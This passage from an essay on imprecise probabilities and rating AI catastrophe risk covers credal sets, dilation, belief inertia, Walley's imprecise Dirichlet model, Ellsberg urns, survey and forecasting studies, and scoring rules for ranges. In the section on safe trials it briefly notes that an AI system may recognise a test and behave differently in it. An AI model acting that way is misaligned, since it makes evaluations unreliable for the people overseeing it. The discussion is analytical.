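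One reader replied that 0.5 is also an exact figure but doesn't sound silly. On this view, the extra digits are absurd because they suggest that the friend's estimate is extremely stable, and because hardly any decision could depend on them. This seems to explain the rain example well, but it works less well when plausible estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, as they can for a catastrophe, because decisions then depend on which estimate you choose.

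DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that our evidence and principles of reasoning sometimes narrow a probability to a range but not to a single number. We might rule out very high and very low probabilities but have no reason to prefer any one of the rest to its neighbours. We could give a best guess if someone demanded one, but that wouldn't show that the guess described our evidence better than the range does.

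Just as an extra dollar may not settle a choice between unranked options, a little more evidence may not settle which of two events is more likely. Suppose an assessor can't judge whether an AI-assisted biological attack or an AI-caused financial crash is more likely in the next decade. If they had judged the two equally likely, reading about one more minor incident involving biology would have tipped them toward the attack, but they still have no view. DiGiovanni, who makes the point with a case about pausing AI development, stresses that the assessor doesn't ignore the new evidence. Every probability in the set moves a little, but not enough to make the same event more likely on all of them.

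This pattern is weaker evidence for ranges than it looks. An assessor could have two different exact credences and be unable to tell by introspection which is higher. A small piece of evidence would then usually leave their order unchanged, and the assessor would be just as unsure of it as before.

*For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* gives a different argument for ranges. The philosopher Gordon Belot described a class of problems that no rational way of forming beliefs seems likely to get right. Yet someone who has exact credences and updates them in the standard way must be certain beforehand that they will get such a problem right. The paper argues that this objection doesn't extend neatly to people with ranges, who can therefore be more modest about their own methods.

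### Being unsure which exact credence is right

Carr thinks that when evidence is unclear, we should be unsure which credence it supports, but we can still have an exact one. In her view, defenders of ranges therefore draw the wrong conclusion from unclear evidence. For example, your credence that the stranger's next object will be toothpaste might be 0.4, even though you seriously doubt that 0.4 is the right response to what you have seen.

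She also argues that the charge of arbitrariness applies to ranges as well as single numbers. If you can't justify 0.4 over 0.41, how can you justify a range from 0.2 to 0.8 over one from 0.2 to 0.80001? A range has two exact endpoints, so it seems to need two unjustified choices instead of one.

If defenders of ranges say that the evidence permits several ranges, they give up the claim that unclear evidence requires a range, because defenders of exact credences can equally say that it permits several exact credences. If defenders of ranges instead say that the only permissible range is 0 to 1 unless you know the objective chances, we would have to give nearly everything the same vacuous range, because we almost never know those chances. Yet we are plainly more confident of some things than of others.

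According to Carr, even Walley more or less concedes the point about endpoints. If a range is meant to describe someone's beliefs completely, it requires distinctions as fine as an exact credence does. Walley usually interprets ranges as incomplete descriptions, which cover only what we have found out about the person. An incomplete description is enough for an assessor who writes "low", since a limit of 1 in 1,000 can be correct without being the tightest limit they would accept. But it is also compatible with an exact credence that nobody has elicited yet, so it doesn't support the normative claim.

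DiGiovanni answers that the endpoints are vague and the exact numbers are a convenience for calculation. Having to make some arbitrary choices when we write down our beliefs doesn't justify making all of them arbitrarily. This is convincing when the choice of endpoint doesn't affect what we do. It is less convincing under Γ-maximin, where a company decides how much to pay for a safeguard by multiplying the loss by its upper probability. For a given loss, the upper endpoint alone then determines the price, so an arbitrary endpoint makes the price arbitrary.

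Carr argues that even if the evidence is indeterminate, so that there is no fact about which exact credence it supports, it doesn't follow that you should have an indeterminate credence. Suppose you promise someone £100 if they wear neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and they turn up in trousers that are a borderline case. It may be indeterminate whether you have to pay, but that doesn't mean you have to pay in some indeterminate way.

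Carr concludes that an exact credence is always rationally permissible, so her argument, like Elga's, doesn't show that a qualitative rating hides a number. She leaves open whether ranges describe actual people better, and deliberately doesn't say which exact credence someone should have when the evidence is unclear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield thinks that evidence always supports an exact credence but that people with limited powers of calculation needn't have one.

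### Averaging the members of a set

If exact endpoints are the problem, we could weight the probabilities in the set, with the weights shrinking gradually towards the edges. Carr argues that this leads back to exact credences, because she takes the weights to be the person's credences about which probabilities the evidence supports. These are second-order probabilities, or probabilities of probabilities. We can use them to average the probabilities in the set, which gives a single number that we can use for decisions in the ordinary way. The average also avoids the trouble with Elga's two bets.

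Someone who maximises expected value needs only the average of their probability estimates to bet on a one-off event. Suppose they give equal weight to two estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, and they should bet exactly as if they were sure of that figure. Their uncertainty about the two estimates will still affect how they respond to new evidence.

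The average depends heavily on the weights. If the higher estimate has a weight of 1% instead of 50%, the average falls by a factor of 50, to about 1 in 10,000. This is the main reason defenders of ranges refuse to average. DiGiovanni argues that each member of the set is already one way of weighing the considerations, and that we had a set because we couldn't tell which way was best. If we don't know how to weigh the considerations, we probably don't know how to weigh the members of the set either, so averaging would hide that uncertainty in the choice of weights.

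Equal weights don't solve this, because there is often more than one way to apply them. The range usually comes from a model with several uncertain inputs, so an analyst could take the midpoint of the final range or calculate a result from the midpoint of each input. If two safeguards each fail with a probability between 0 and 0.2, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 0.04. The midpoint of that range is 0.02, but the midpoints of the inputs give 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

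DiGiovanni is also not persuaded by the argument that we would choose some set of weights if we had to. Those weights might be the best exact answer, but that wouldn't make an exact answer better than a range. Defenders of averaging can fairly reply that our guesses about weights may contain some information. DiGiovanni answers that in unfamiliar subjects our intuitions may also be systematically biased, and that we may be unable to tell whether the information outweighs the bias. Whether exact guesses do contain information is partly a question about forecasting records and how to score a forecaster who gives a range.

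### How a range responds to evidence

People with exact credences update them by conditioning, which means their new credence in a claim is their earlier credence in it given what they have since learned. People with ranges normally condition every probability function in their credal set, and the results form the new set.

Say your range for some claim is 0.01 to 0.5, and you get evidence that is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The evidence multiplies every member's odds by ten:

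| Evidence received | Lowest member | Highest member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| One piece | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Two independent pieces | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Three independent pieces | 0.91 | 0.999 |

The range widens before it narrows. The highest member's odds are always 99 times the lowest member's, but that ratio makes a large difference to probabilities in the middle of the scale and very little near 1. So good evidence can widen a range. Anthropic raised its rating and said that it was less certain than before, which can happen even to someone who updates perfectly.

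In this example, failing to find the evidence would have narrowed the range. If the evidence has a 50% chance of appearing when the claim is true and a 5% chance when it is false, its absence changes the range to about 0.005 to 0.34. In some stranger cases, the range gets wider whatever you learn.

### White's painted coin

The philosopher Roger White described a case of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses in detail. You know nothing about a claim X, so your range for it is 0 to 1. White knows whether X is true. He takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that you can't see which side is heads, and tosses it.

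Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5. Then you see that "X" is facing up. If X is true, "X" is on the heads side, so the coin has landed heads. If X is false, it has landed tails. Your credence in heads should now equal your credence in X, which ranges from 0 to 1. Seeing "not X" would have widened your credence in heads to the same range. This widening, whatever the evidence turns out to be, is called dilation.

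White thinks this shows that something is wrong with ranges. You know nothing about X, so seeing "X" on a coin doesn't seem to tell you anything about heads. And if you know that your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whatever you see, it seems that it should be 0 to 1 already, because people normally think we should adopt an opinion now if we are sure that we will rationally hold it once we know more.

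Defenders reply that each committee member behaves sensibly. A member who gives X a probability of 0.9 will move to 0.9 for heads on seeing "X" and to 0.1 on seeing "not X". These are equally likely, so the member's expected future credence is 0.5, the same as their current credence. Another member, who gives X a probability of 0.1, moves in the opposite direction. The range ends up as 0 to 1 either way, but each member's credence depends on which face is seen, so the two outcomes produce different credal sets. The range for "heads, and X faces up" was also wide from the start, running from 0 to 0.5, so your opinions about the coin were never as precise as the single figure for heads suggested.

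This answers the charge that dilation is inconsistent, but dilation can still cost you money. Suppose someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 40 cents. Before looking at the coin, you expect to gain 10 cents and would buy the ticket. After looking, your lowest expected value for buying it is a loss of 40 cents, so under Γ-maximin you would refuse. If you could foresee this, you would pay up to 10 cents not to look. In 1967 the statistician I.J. Good showed, roughly, that free information never has negative expected value for someone with exact credences. Only part of that result seems to hold for people with ranges.

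### Ranges that never learn

A range can also fail to respond to evidence at all. Let p be a member's probability for a claim before some evidence arrives, and let a and b be the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. The member's new probability is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

A member that starts at 0 or 1 stays there. Between those values, the updated probability rises smoothly with p, so the set still covers the whole range from 0 to 1. For example, evidence ten times likelier if the claim is true will raise most members' probabilities, but a member that started at about 0.1% will end up at only 1%. Stronger evidence doesn't narrow the range either, because a vacuous set always contains members that start low enough to stay near 0. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

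It also affects ratings that set only an upper limit. Suppose "low" means any probability below 1 in 1,000, and we then receive evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The upper probability rises to about 0.5, but the lower probability stays at 0. Because alarming evidence can't raise the lower probability, no finite amount of it could justify saying that the catastrophe was probable. A rating like "low, but still not negligible" avoids this because its range starts above 0.

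Walley didn't find inertia troubling. He thought vacuous ranges were a trivial model of a trivial state, complete ignorance, and that nobody should expect useful conclusions from them. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that a vacuous range is never a legitimate state of belief. Under either response, if the mystery coin doesn't justify a range from 0 to 1, defenders have to say which narrower range it does justify, and they face Carr's question about endpoints again.

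### Learning from safe trials

Walley proposed a model that starts with almost no opinions but can still learn. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains it with Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles. We draw six marbles, which are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. How probable is it that the next will be red?

Anyone who starts by treating all the possibilities as equally likely has to decide what the possibilities are. With "red" and "not red", the usual calculation gives 2/8. With red, blue and green, it gives 2/9, and with ten possible colours it gives 2/16. Walley's model gives one range for all of these. If we have seen an outcome a times in n trials, its probability on the next trial is between

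a / (n + s) and (a + s) / (n + s)

where s is a number that we choose in advance. With s = 2, the range for red is 1/8 to 3/8, however we classify the other colours.

Each prior in Walley's set is equivalent to having already seen s imaginary marbles, and the priors differ only in the colours of those marbles. Before the first draw, the probability of red therefore ranges from 0 to 1. Because s is small, the range soon narrows as marbles are drawn. A completely vacuous set would also include priors equivalent to millions of imaginary marbles, which a few draws would barely change.

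Bernard notes that s is the number of observations needed to halve the width of the range. If s is very large, we learn almost nothing, and if it is close to 0, a single red marble nearly convinces us that all the marbles are red. The recommended values are 1 and 2. In problems with two outcomes, the range for s = 1 covers the answers that several competing statistical methods give. That is a reasonable basis for choosing 1, although the choice doesn't follow from the evidence about the marbles. Seamus Bradley argues more broadly that some forms of imprecise probability do better overall than exact probabilities when judged on coherence, learning from evidence and indifference to irrelevant changes in how a problem is presented.

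The model shows how much evidence it takes to support a small probability. Suppose a system has gone through 98 trials without a failure. With s = 2, the probability of failure on the next trial is between 0 and 0.02 (2/100). Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 19,998 trials without a failure, or 9,999 with s = 1. The lower bound stays at 0 throughout because the system might never fail.

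These figures assume that the trials are exchangeable, which means that the order of the results doesn't affect how probable we think a sequence is. If there will be exactly one failure, for example, we must think it equally likely to come in any trial. This is easy to accept for marbles drawn from a well-shaken bag.

Exchangeability is much harder to accept for an AI system that a company tests and then deploys. The company chooses the tests, while users bring problems nobody anticipated, and some deliberately look for inputs that cause failures. In deployment the system may have more access and longer tasks, and its mistakes can affect real people or other systems. The system may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Any of these differences might lead an assessor to think a single failure is more likely to come in the first month of deployment than in the last month of testing.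 If so, the trials aren't exchangeable, and the bound of 0.02 applies only to the next test.

An assessor can connect test results to deployment by making another judgment. If they think failure is at most ten times as likely in a deployment trial as in a test, 98 successful tests give an upper bound of 0.2 on the probability of failure in a deployment trial. But the factor of ten doesn't come from the tests. And a company usually can't run trials of a catastrophe, so it has to count smaller failures and then judge how often one would lead to a catastrophe.

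### Dropping the members that predicted badly

Another remedy for inertia is to change the updating rule. Ordinary conditioning keeps every member that gave the evidence a nonzero probability. The Alpha Cut rule also removes members that predicted the evidence badly. We choose a fraction α, find the highest probability any member gave the evidence, and keep only the members that gave it at least α times that probability. We then condition the remaining members on the evidence as usual.

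Suppose again that the evidence has a 50% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Members that assign the claim a probability of 1 assign the evidence a probability of 0.5, the highest in the set. With α set at one half, we keep the members that assign the evidence at least 0.25, which are those that started at 0.44 or higher for the claim. After updating, the range narrows from 0 to 1 to 0.89 to 1.

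Alpha Cut has overcome the inertia, but perhaps too well, since one piece of evidence has taken us from having no idea to being almost sure. If α is set at one tenth instead, the rule removes nothing and the range stays at 0 to 1. As with second-order weights, the result depends on a number that the evidence doesn't supply.

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, find problems with how Alpha Cut represents a lack of evidence, protects people from sets of bets that guarantee an overall loss, and performs in a betting task. They think anyone willing to accept Alpha Cut's drawbacks would do better with a rival approach called Calibration.

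### Exact and imprecise players in a betting game

The betting task comes from a series of computer simulations that test whether players who use ranges of probabilities decide well while they are still learning. Players with exact probabilities and players with ranges end up behaving in much the same way in the long run, so Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis studied the short run in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*.

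In each game, a player sees four tosses of a coin and can then bet on the next one. The computer picks a random price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The player can buy the ticket, sell it or do nothing. A test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and players remember all the tosses they have seen. The researchers used coins with a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of heads, and gave every player the same tosses and prices.

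One player, Stan, had exact credences. Stan began by treating every bias as equally likely and always chose the option with the highest expected winnings. The other players had sets of probabilities, some biased towards heads and others towards tails. There is no standard way to make decisions with a set, so the researchers tried nine rules.

Stan made significantly more money on average than the imprecise players. The difference was consistent for the most biased coins. With the other coins, some imprecise players did as well as Stan, but none did better. Stan was also better at avoiding an overall loss, which is surprising because people often recommend ranges as the cautious choice.

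Walley's model helps explain the result. Suppose the first four tosses are all heads. Stan's credence in heads is 5/6, or 0.83, while Walley's range with s = 2 is 0.67 to 1. If the ticket costs 0.75, Stan buys it, but a player who trades only when every probability in the range favors the trade does nothing. If the coin has a 90% chance of heads, Stan's purchase gains 0.15 on average. In the simulations, some imprecise players missed many early winnings of this kind, so they had less to offset their later losses, and others bet when they shouldn't have.

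Radzvilas and colleagues call this the ambiguity dilemma. A player can do better by starting with a narrower set, but a narrower set represents less accurately how little the player knows. The problem is much more common than inertia because it arises with sets that learn, but more slowly. None of the nine rules avoided it. Peden and colleagues add that no other player tested so far, including those who use belief functions, has beaten Stan.

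These results are good evidence against wide ranges in problems like the game, where the same kind of trial repeats many times, each loss is small and the player soon learns the outcome. Players also knew that the tosses were exchangeable. A single decision about a possible catastrophe has none of these features, and Peden and colleagues acknowledge that one task can't settle how the theories compare on every decision problem.

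Stan's starting point would also be strange for a company to adopt. Stan's credence is always the midpoint of Walley's range with s = 2, so a company that used the same rule would have a credence in catastrophe of 50% before any trials and 1% after 98 safe ones. To justify a figure like 1 in 100,000 after so few trials, the company would need to start with a strong opinion that the system was safe, and it couldn't learn from the trials how strong that opinion should be.

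## Experiments, surveys and forecasting records on words, points and ranges

The imprecision reply includes the psychological claim that people who describe a risk in words often have no exact credence. Introspection won't settle this, since someone who finds no exact number may have missed it. Researchers have therefore studied which bets people choose, how they answer surveys that accept ranges, and how much accuracy forecasts lose when converted from numbers into words.

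### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known evidence comes from an urn like the one described earlier, with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used examples of this kind to argue that many reasonable people don't choose as Savage's theory requires. Someone draws one marble, and you choose twice between bets with the same prize:

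| Choice | One bet wins on | The other wins on |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Blue |
| Second | Red or yellow | Blue or yellow |

Many people prefer red in the first choice and "blue or yellow" in the second. In both cases they pick the bet whose chance they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "blue or yellow".

No single probability function fits both preferences. Preferring red to blue implies that blue has a probability below 1/3. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that yellow also has a probability below 1/3. But the probabilities of blue and yellow must add up to 2/3, so they can't both be below 1/3.

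The choices don't even give a consistent ranking. If preferring to bet on an event means thinking it more likely, people rank red above blue, then reverse the order when yellow is added to both. That breaks de Finetti's additivity condition. Ellsberg concluded that we can't infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, "even approximately or qualitatively", although the behaviour is deliberate and follows a simple rule. One rule that produces it is Γ-maximin, which here means choosing the bet with the highest minimum probability of winning. That minimum is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

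Ellsberg relied on thought experiments, which can't establish how common the pattern is. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three states. People knew that one state had a probability of 1/3 and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. Prices changed between problems, and anyone who disliked the ambiguity could avoid it by buying equal amounts of the two securities whose probabilities of paying out were unknown.

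The researchers compared two models of each person's choices. One treats all three states as equally likely. The other gives separate weights to the best and worst cases for the ambiguous securities, as someone with a range of probabilities might. The single-probability model was the better fit for 44.8% of people, and the ambiguity model was the better fit for 42.9%. On average, people gave the worst case only slightly more weight than the best case, which is a mild aversion to ambiguity. Their choices were about as consistent with expected utility as those in a matching experiment where everyone knew all three probabilities.

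A model with a single probability describes the choices of nearly half of these 154 people better than the leading alternative does. No model fits closely, because only 20 of them made choices perfectly consistent with maximising any sensible utility function.

Avoiding an ambiguous bet also doesn't prove that someone has a range of probabilities. The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky suggested in 1995 that people avoid such bets when comparing them with a more familiar one makes them feel ignorant. Someone could then have a credence of exactly 1/3 in blue and still prefer to bet on red. In *Ambiguity aversion* (2010), Arló-Costa and Helzner defend indeterminate probabilities as an explanation of Ellsberg's examples. The examples show fairly clearly that choices needn't reveal a single probability, but they don't establish what people believe.

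### Undecided or indifferent?

An experimenter who wants to find gaps in people's preferences has to distinguish them from ties. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose more than one item from each. Most came close to maximising a utility function, and most had at least one real indifference, typically more than three. Someone who won't pick a single option may therefore think that several are equally good.

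A small improvement, like the extra dollar in earlier examples, can help to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank. In a 2019 study, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let people choose between a bet with a known chance and an ambiguous bet, or leave the choice to a random device. Some people kept using the device as the known chance changed, which we would expect if they couldn't rank the bets, but also if they enjoyed randomising.

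In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people report that they couldn't rank two gambles. About 40% did so at least once, but not often. These gaps in ranking were about as common among people with precise beliefs as among people with imprecise ones, and they also appeared when the probabilities were known. This suggests that the gaps came more from tastes than from beliefs, which fits awkwardly with the imprecision reply because that reply relies on gaps in belief.

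*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews experiments in which people's preferences differ systematically depending on whether they choose between options directly or use "matching", adjusting one option until they consider it as good as another. The review takes such reversals as a sign that people have no clear preference between some pairs of options. If a company's choices implied one break-even probability and its stated prices implied another, it would be hard to say which was the hidden number.

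### What readers take from words

Words do sometimes hide a number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the chiefs reported to President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

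Publishing a numerical scale for probability words doesn't fully stop readers from interpreting them differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its terms numerically, and "very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. Their answers varied widely and were less extreme than the panel intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

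This is good evidence for publishing numbers, but it doesn't favour exact ones. An assessor with a credal set could honestly write "very likely (above 90%)", because that gives a bound rather than an exact probability.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more eager to gather more information. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, stating them as numbers made their overconfidence worse.

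### Letting people answer with a range

Most surveys ask for a single percentage, so they can't tell us whether people would rather give a range. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, added questions to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. They asked people without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it, then followed up in two steps:

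1. Was the answer an exact number, or had the person rounded or approximated it?
2. If the person had rounded or approximated, what was the exact number, or the range, that they had in mind?

Nearly half of respondents gave a range for the probability of dementia. The survey also asked about buying long-term care insurance and entering a nursing home, and over 60% of respondents gave a range for at least one outcome. The median range was 20 percentage points wide. A tenth of the ranges were 10 points wide or less, and another tenth were 80 points or more. Among respondents who had an exact number in mind, almost a third had rounded it in their first answer.

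These people had all given a single number when the survey asked for one, so being able to name a number on request is poor evidence of an exact credence. For a sizeable share of those who gave a range, the first number fell outside it.

The survey doesn't rule out hidden numbers. The follow-up question may have invited vagueness, or people may have had exact credences and been unsure what they were. But two findings count against a simple version of this objection. More educated people were less likely to round and more likely to give a range, so the ranges don't seem to come from trouble with percentages. The published version, *Precise or imprecise probabilities?* (2022), found that imprecision about long-term care fell substantially when people could suppose they knew whether they would have dementia. If ranges were only a habit of vague answering, this information shouldn't have made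 much difference.

More than half of the respondents either said that their first answer for dementia was exact or gave an exact number when asked again. This is evidence against the view that nobody has exact credences about such things. Only some people seem to lack exact credences, and the same person can have a range for one outcome and an exact figure for another.

People also draw finer distinctions in some parts of the probability scale than in others. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, found that answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5% did the reverse. This matters for risk ratings, which are mostly about low probabilities. An assessor who can't choose between 40% and 50% might still be able to choose between 1% and 3%.

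### How much accuracy rounding costs

If a forecaster's judgment is no finer than "low", "medium" or "high", replacing their percentages with those words should lose nothing of value. Friedman and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Their data include 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

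They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider category. With three equal categories, for instance, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. This imitates a reader who knows only that the forecaster had "high confidence". Two categories imitate phrases such as "we assess", which convey little more than that something is likely. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became:

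| Forecasters | Official US scale (7 terms) | 7 equal categories | 3 categories | 2 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year. Their percentage losses from rounding are very large partly because their errors were already so small. A forecaster who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to seven equal categories changes the 2% to about 7% and the score to 0.005, which is nearly 13 times worse but still very good. The median losses for superforecasters were smaller, ranging from 1.7% on the official scale to 141.7% with two categories.

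Even so, this is the best evidence against the view that judgments about complicated events are no finer than the words we use for them. The forecasters' extra precision contained real information, and removing it reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most. Working in a team and an hour of training were both associated with more useful precision, whereas education and numeracy made little difference.

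The results are weaker evidence against ranges than against vague words. Rounding to the seven-term official scale, which defines each term by a numerical range, reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories at which rounding no longer detectably reduced accuracy. That number averaged 6.1 across questions, making each category about 16 percentage points wide. For individual superforecasters, the average was 11.3 categories, or about 9 points each. Smaller differences may still have contained some information, since the test was conservative.

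The study also can't show that the forecasters had exact credences before anyone asked, because the project's website accepted only numbers. A forecaster who started with a range of 60–75% and settled on 70% would have contributed a useful number without having had it in mind beforehand. The results are strong evidence that stating numbers is useful, but much weaker evidence that the numbers were already there.

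### From elections to catastrophes

On average, people made these forecasts 76 days before the question closed. A judge could check each question's outcome, and forecasters got feedback within the year. Friedman and colleagues say they can't use their data to describe forecasts made several years ahead.

Uniqueness alone isn't a good reason to doubt that such results extend to unprecedented catastrophes, though it is a common one. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on which other events we group it with. Russia's 2012 presidential election happened only once, but forecasters could still say something useful about it by looking at other elections.

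Very low probabilities are a bigger problem because a forecasting record of this size can't test them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 380 independent events a probability of 1 in 1,000, another gives each 1 in 10,000, and none of the events happens. That result had a probability of 68% on the first forecaster's estimates and 96% on the second's. The record therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.4, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

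The tournament results are also mixed at the low end of the scale. Rounding forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that category made superforecasters' Brier scores 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, the average score got 3.4% worse, but the median improved slightly. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced near-certainty more heavily, both the average and the median for this whole group improved. So whether a very low figure contains more information than the word "remote" depends a lot on who gives it. These results don't show whether anyone can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

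Forecasters will give figures for catastrophes when asked. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters, answered questions about existential and catastrophic risks. Most such forecasts will be hard to score for a long time, and no one could score a forecast of extinction if extinction happened.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a useful intermediate case, since it has few precedents but does produce results that we can check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some of the larger misses were:

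| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

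Todd expected more AI progress than most forecasters did on both tests, but still far too little. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still put the chance of a solution that year at 5%.

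Other forecasts are harder to judge. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A solution as early as 2026 wouldn't refute that forecast. The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, which was a lot. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

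These misses show that a good record in one field doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. The panel's 60 superforecasters include some from the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Alexander describes a similar problem with AI forecasters. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse when researchers tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A single mistake about the general pace of AI could have caused most of the panel's misses, so we shouldn't count each one as separate evidence.

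Todd's review gives some support to advocates of numbers, because he could find his mistakes only by comparing figures with outcomes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. If he had written only that progress would be "fast", he would have found it much harder to see what had gone wrong.

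Defenders of ranges warn against splitting the difference between two trends, as Todd did. His halfway figure fitted neither trend, while a range would have included both. But a range that ended at the faster trend might still have been too low, since Todd says he also gave too little weight to further acceleration.

In one of his own forecasts, Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about 6 hours, with an interval of roughly 5 to 9 hours. That interval is a range of task lengths, not probabilities, so someone with an exact probability for every possible length could give the same one. A credal set would allow several probabilities for the same outcome, such as anything from 10% to 40% for a length above 9 hours.

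### Why honest ranges are hard to score

A forecasting tournament for ranges would need a way to score them. For exact probabilities, the Brier score does this well. If your credence in rain is 0.3 and you report r, your expected penalty is

0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.3)²

This is smallest when r is 0.3, so you do best by reporting what you believe. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

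Suppose your range for the chance of rain is 0.2 to 0.4. If we scored a range by its best-scoring member, everyone would report 0 to 1 and never be penalized. If we used the worst-scoring member, you would do better to report exactly 0.3, because your penalty would fall from 0.64 to 0.49 if it rained and from 0.16 to 0.09 if it didn't. If we used the midpoint, 0.3 would score the same as 0.2 to 0.4, so you would have no reason to report the range.

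Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that a cleverer formula won't help. They assume that a forecaster with a range considers honesty best only if it has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every probability in the range. The main steps are:

1. A forecaster with no idea about rain has a range of 0 to 1, which includes 0.7. If honesty is best for them, then reporting "0 to 1" must be at least as good as reporting "0.7" when the probability is 0.7.
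2. A forecaster with an exact credence of 0.7 must do at least as well by reporting "0.7" as by reporting "0 to 1".
3. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score when the probability is 0.7. The same reasoning applies to every other probability.

Someone who has worked out an exact probability then expects no better score than they would get by saying "anything from 0 to 1". The Brier score can't meet this condition. An honest forecaster with an exact credence p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is a curve. The report "0 to 1" has one fixed penalty for rain and another for no rain, so its expected penalty is a straight line. A rule can make the two equal for every p only by removing the curve, which rewards forecasters for reporting an exact credence honestly. Singh and colleagues conclude that a rule that never penalizes honesty must give every report the same score,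 so no rule can be strictly proper for ranges.

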